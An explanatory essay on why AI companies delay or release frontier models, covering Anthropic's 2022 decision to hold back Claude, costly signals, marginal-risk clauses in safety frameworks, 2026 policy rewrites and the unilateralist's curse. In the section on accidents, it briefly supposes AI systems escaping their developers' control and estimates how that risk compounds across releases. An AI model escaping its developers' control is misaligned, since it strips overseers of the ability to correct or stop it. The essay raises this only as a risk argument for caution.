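A company trying to avoid a race worries more about its product's success than its mistakes, because an impressive chatbot would show rivals what is possible and attract money to the field. It would therefore sometimes behave differently from a company protecting its reputation, which worries about mistakes.

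| Situation | Protecting its reputation | Avoiding a race |
|---|---|---|
| The product turns out very good | Less reason to wait | More reason to wait |
| The company could run a small private trial | Acceptable if the testers are discreet | Risky if rivals might hear of it |
| A rival launches | Good news, because the rival takes the blame | Bad news, because the race has begun |
| The public reacts angrily to the rival's product | Keeps waiting | Has nothing left to prevent, so may release anyway |

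A company trying to avoid a race would prefer that nobody launched, so only a company protecting its reputation has a reason to want a rival to go first.

As with Google, records from before the rival's launch would be the best evidence of motive. A financial loss from waiting is also evidence if the company expected it. A company may also have waited because it thought its own product was dangerous, and its behavior after the rival's launch helps to identify that motive. The launch ends any hope of preventing a race but doesn't make the company's product safer, so a company with this motive should keep holding the product back.

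In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, even though Anthropic had just put a new model on sale, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Anthropic's decision in 2022

Amodei described the decision on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, NDTV reported. He said that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. Anthropic feared that releasing Claude would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Then another company released a model, the race began, and Anthropic felt free to release its own. Amodei thought the delay had probably given the world a few more months and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

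Amodei had given a similar account two years earlier, in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune but chose to continue internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that waiting had been right, but said "it's not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

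Fear for its reputation explains Anthropic's decision less well than Google's. Anthropic had no older product that a faulty chatbot could damage, and in the earlier worked example the firm with less to lose launches. Its staff were also in awe of Claude, which gave them reason to fear a race rather than embarrassment. But Anthropic had presented itself as the company most committed to safety, so one widely reported dangerous answer might have hurt it more than it would have hurt another start-up.

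Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. This suggests the company had been more worried about a race than about the model itself, although the extra testing may also have reassured it. Anthropic wrote that month that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. The statement supports Amodei's later account and was made much closer to the events, but both came after ChatGPT's release.

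By waiting, Anthropic could have given the world at most a few more months before the race began. If it had launched in late summer and caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the race would have begun about three months sooner. A chatbot from a little-known start-up might have caused less, in which case waiting made less difference.

### What a costly signal can prove

One way to judge a motive that nobody can observe is to ask whether a company interested only in profit would have acted in the same way. This is the idea behind a costly signal. *Decoding Intentions*, a report published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the term for statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it goes back on its word. The cost may be political, reputational or financial. The report describes four kinds:

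- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall in the future, as when a company agrees to continuing inspection.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is an example.

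The CSET report treats Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company went without revenue for as long as it waited. It contrasts this with the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks in March 2023. Researchers thought well of the system card, but CSET judged it less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous preview, built on a model that its customers were already using. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

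How strongly a company's restraint shows concern for safety depends on what the company expected to lose and gain by waiting. Suppose a company expects a launch to earn it $100 million, and expects that holding back would earn it a reputation for caution worth $30 million, through easier hiring and more willing investors. A company that cared only about profit would launch, so one that holds back must care about something besides money. If the reputation were worth $150 million, the profit-seeking company would hold back too, so restraint would not be evidence of concern for safety.

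Perrigo's estimate of billions relies on hindsight. In the summer of 2022, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic probably expected to give up much less than it did. Its decision to wait is still evidence of sincerity, but weaker than the eventual cost suggests.

### Reasons to doubt the signal

Holding a product back can fail to prevent a race if rivals hear about the product. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's staff knew of Claude in 2022 and hurried to release ChatGPT as a result. The evidence is thin, and one commentator who proposed this in an online discussion gave it only about a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, Anthropic helped to start the race just by building Claude. A public launch would probably have done more to start one, though, because ChatGPT's popularity attracted so many competitors and so much money. The suspicion, if correct, would count against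 the effectiveness of Anthropic's restraint but not its sincerity.

Anthropic's sincerity is difficult to establish because nobody outside the company could check its reasons. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which two competing AI labs each have private evidence of danger and choose whether to share it. A lab may ignore a rival's warning if it suspects the rival of exaggerating to slow it down, and sharing only the most alarming evidence adds to the suspicion. In the model, a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it can almost verify the evidence itself. By that standard, Anthropic's silence in 2022 could not have persuaded OpenAI of any danger, because it gave OpenAI no evidence to verify.

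Restraint also helped Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings, because they saw the decision to withhold Claude as putting safety ahead of money. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". A more sceptical analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's defence work, policy campaigns and limits on military use as parts of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

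A company can benefit from a decision it made for other reasons, and Anthropic could not have counted on this reputational benefit in 2022. Much of it depended on another company launching a chatbot that became famous, since few people would otherwise have heard what Anthropic had given up. But the benefit is now well known, so a company that withholds a model today sends a weaker signal than Anthropic did.

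Anthropic's later conduct is hard to interpret. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. This disappointed people who had gathered from Anthropic's staff that the company meant to stay slightly behind the leaders, although there is little evidence that it ever promised to. The release is consistent with Amodei's account, because the race was well under way by then, but it shows that a company that wanted to avoid starting a race may see little reason for restraint once one has started.

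Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. One company's restraint does not change those incentives. He told Perrigo he wanted to change them, partly by publishing safety commitments that competitors would feel pressure to match. Several competitors did publish commitments, but many of the commitments, including Anthropic's, came to depend on what rivals did.

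### Marginal-risk clauses

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says what dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London.

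Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to existing risk. A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax a safeguard when a rival has already released a comparably risky model, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little risk. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks measured risk against competitors' models, some only by implication.

| Company | What the framework said in October 2025 |
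|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer built or released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
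| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considered whether a model helped attackers materially more than public research and existing tools |

Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm rigorously that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

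Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, after previously ruling out anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI's clause is narrower than the report suggests, since it lets the company adjust its safeguards but not drop them altogether.

#### Why these clauses favour followers

A company can use such a clause only after another developer has acted. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and the same policy, and each needs six months to build the safeguards their policy requires. If one releases its model with full safeguards, the other gains nothing from the clause. But if a third company with no policy releases a similar model with weak safeguards, both may be able to release theirs after two months of work instead of six. Either company would have had to work the other four months if it had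 launched before the third.

A rival's release can also lower the reputational risk of launching. The story is by then familiar to journalists, the public has begun to expect certain faults, and the company can truthfully say that a comparable product is already available. A company with a marginal-risk clause has put that defence into its formal policy in advance.

OpenAI's conditions restore some of the reputational risk, because a company that has to announce weaker safeguards invites the criticism it might hope to avoid. Williams and colleagues add that relaxing a safeguard could increase legal liability, because the safeguard shows that the company foresaw the danger.

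A company may also not be helped by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a case in which someone works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

#### Whether the extra risk is really small

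The reasoning behind the clauses is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another chatbot, a second chatbot that gives it may add little danger. But this assumes that the terrorist knows about the first one, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold.

The number of users a company has also affects how much harm weaker safeguards do. Suppose one user in a million asks for serious help with a weapon. A rival with 10 million users has ten such people, and its safeguards stop 60% of them, so four get help. A company with a billion users has 1,000, and its safeguards stop 95%, so 50 get help. If that company weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 65%, they are still stronger than the rival's, but 350 people get help instead of 50. This assumes that people don't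 switch chatbots. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, but only if the company estimates the effect correctly.

The clauses are even harder to justify for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a rival's equally bad chatbot does not protect anyone from it, and more users mean more injuries. A second release also adds to the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping and a second independently has the same chance, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

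Companies would also find it hard to apply the clauses accurately. They have to judge a rival's model, the rival's safeguards and the effect of weakening their own safeguards, usually without access to the rival's records. Even their own models are difficult to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter protections without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure may be inclined to overestimate how dangerous its rival's model is and how safe its own is.

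### What changed in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy began with strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new policy begins with less protection, and Anthropic will adopt stricter measures if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not weaken any protections already in place.

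An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company was also under financial pressure. A week before the rewrite, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible". The same month, he told Kamath's listeners about the commercial sacrifice of 2022.

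The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet. Under the policy, if a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who own no shares in the company and elect some of the board. If Anthropic also thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'.

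One of the policy's commitments resembles the 2022 decision. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could take over or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress would therefore end the obligation, much as ChatGPT's launch ended the wait in 2022. This time Anthropic has announced the rule in advance, so outsiders can check whether the company follows it.

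Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it would probably break. But they also point out that the old promise made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to a company's reputation. Breaking the promise would have caused a scandal, whereas a company that publishes a report admitting high risk and then releases the model anyway will attract less attention. They worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

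Other companies have revised their policies too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, says the risk added by a Google release is "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Meta replaced its framework the same month, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new one more rigorous.

In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The marginal-risk clause was mostly hypothetical while models were well below such thresholds, but it matters much more once several companies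 are close to them.

### When every company waits for another

If several companies each plan to wait until a rival has released, the least patient one determines when they all release. Suppose four companies have similar models and plan to release them in 3, 12, 18 and 24 months, but each will follow within two months if another goes first. All four models will be public by month 5. Those dates would stay the same even if the three more cautious companies doubled their planned delays, but if the least cautious company waited until month 10, the others would have until month 12.

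The company that goes first may be the one that worries least about safety, or the one with least to lose, like the start-up in the earlier example. Marginal-risk clauses can spread low standards in the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that these clauses let the least responsible developer set the industry's baseline.

The outcome can be bad even if every company is equally careful and well-intentioned. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, the group will act too often, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough to make the action happen.

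Suppose five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release. Each studies the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten companies, it is 65%. If the five companies instead decided by majority vote, a release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1%.

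Real companies probably don't make errors independently, because they use similar tests and read the same research. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 10% however many companies there were. For five companies, the real chance is presumably between 10% and 41%. A mistake matters more when companies copy one another, because one company's mistake can then lead to five releases.

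Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a member of such a group should be more reluctant to act than it would be on its own judgement alone. A company that alone thinks a release is safe should consider why the others are holding back, and treat their restraint as a sign that it may be wrong. In the example with independent errors, each of the five companies would have to cut its own chance of error from 10% to about 2% to bring the group's risk down to 10%.

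This advice is hard to follow when companies wait for different reasons. In November 2022, OpenAI could have noticed that Google was holding back a chatbot. But if Google was mainly protecting its reputation and its search business, its restraint was weak evidence that a chatbot was dangerous to the public. Anthropic's restraint would have been more informative if OpenAI had known about it and the reasons for it. Companies that wait for safety reasons therefore do more good if they say so, although rivals might also learn from the announcement that there is something worth racing for.

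### The case for releasing early

Many people in AI favor early release, contrary to the argument so far, because they think the public cannot prepare for a technology it has never seen. Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. If companies instead improve their models in private for years, the first one the public sees will be a much bigger shock.

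ChatGPT's release offers some support for this view. Perrigo writes that it alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had been worrying about for years, and in July 2023 Amodei testified about them to US senators. The senators would probably have been less interested if no powerful chatbot had been available to the public. But Perrigo also writes that ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment, which must have shortened the time to prepare.

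The disagreement depends largely on how much a launch speeds up development. Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in ten years whatever happens, and society starts to prepare only when it sees a capable chatbot. A launch today allows ten years of preparation and a launch in two years allows eight, so waiting does harm. Now suppose a launch attracts so much money that the dangerous system arrives six years after it. Society gets six years to prepare whenever the launch happens, and waiting two years postpones the danger by two years. ChatGPT's launch both started preparation and sped up development, and it is not clear which effect was larger.

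A company can try to get some of both benefits by releasing a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged a broad release irresponsible. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies, so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models. This gives those best placed to respond some time to prepare, but it mainly helps the companies selected, and rivals also learn from it what is possible.

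Staged release works better if rivals also hold back, but the case for early release gives them a reason not to. A model reaches the public if even one company accepts that case, and a company that wants users has a strong incentive to find it convincing.
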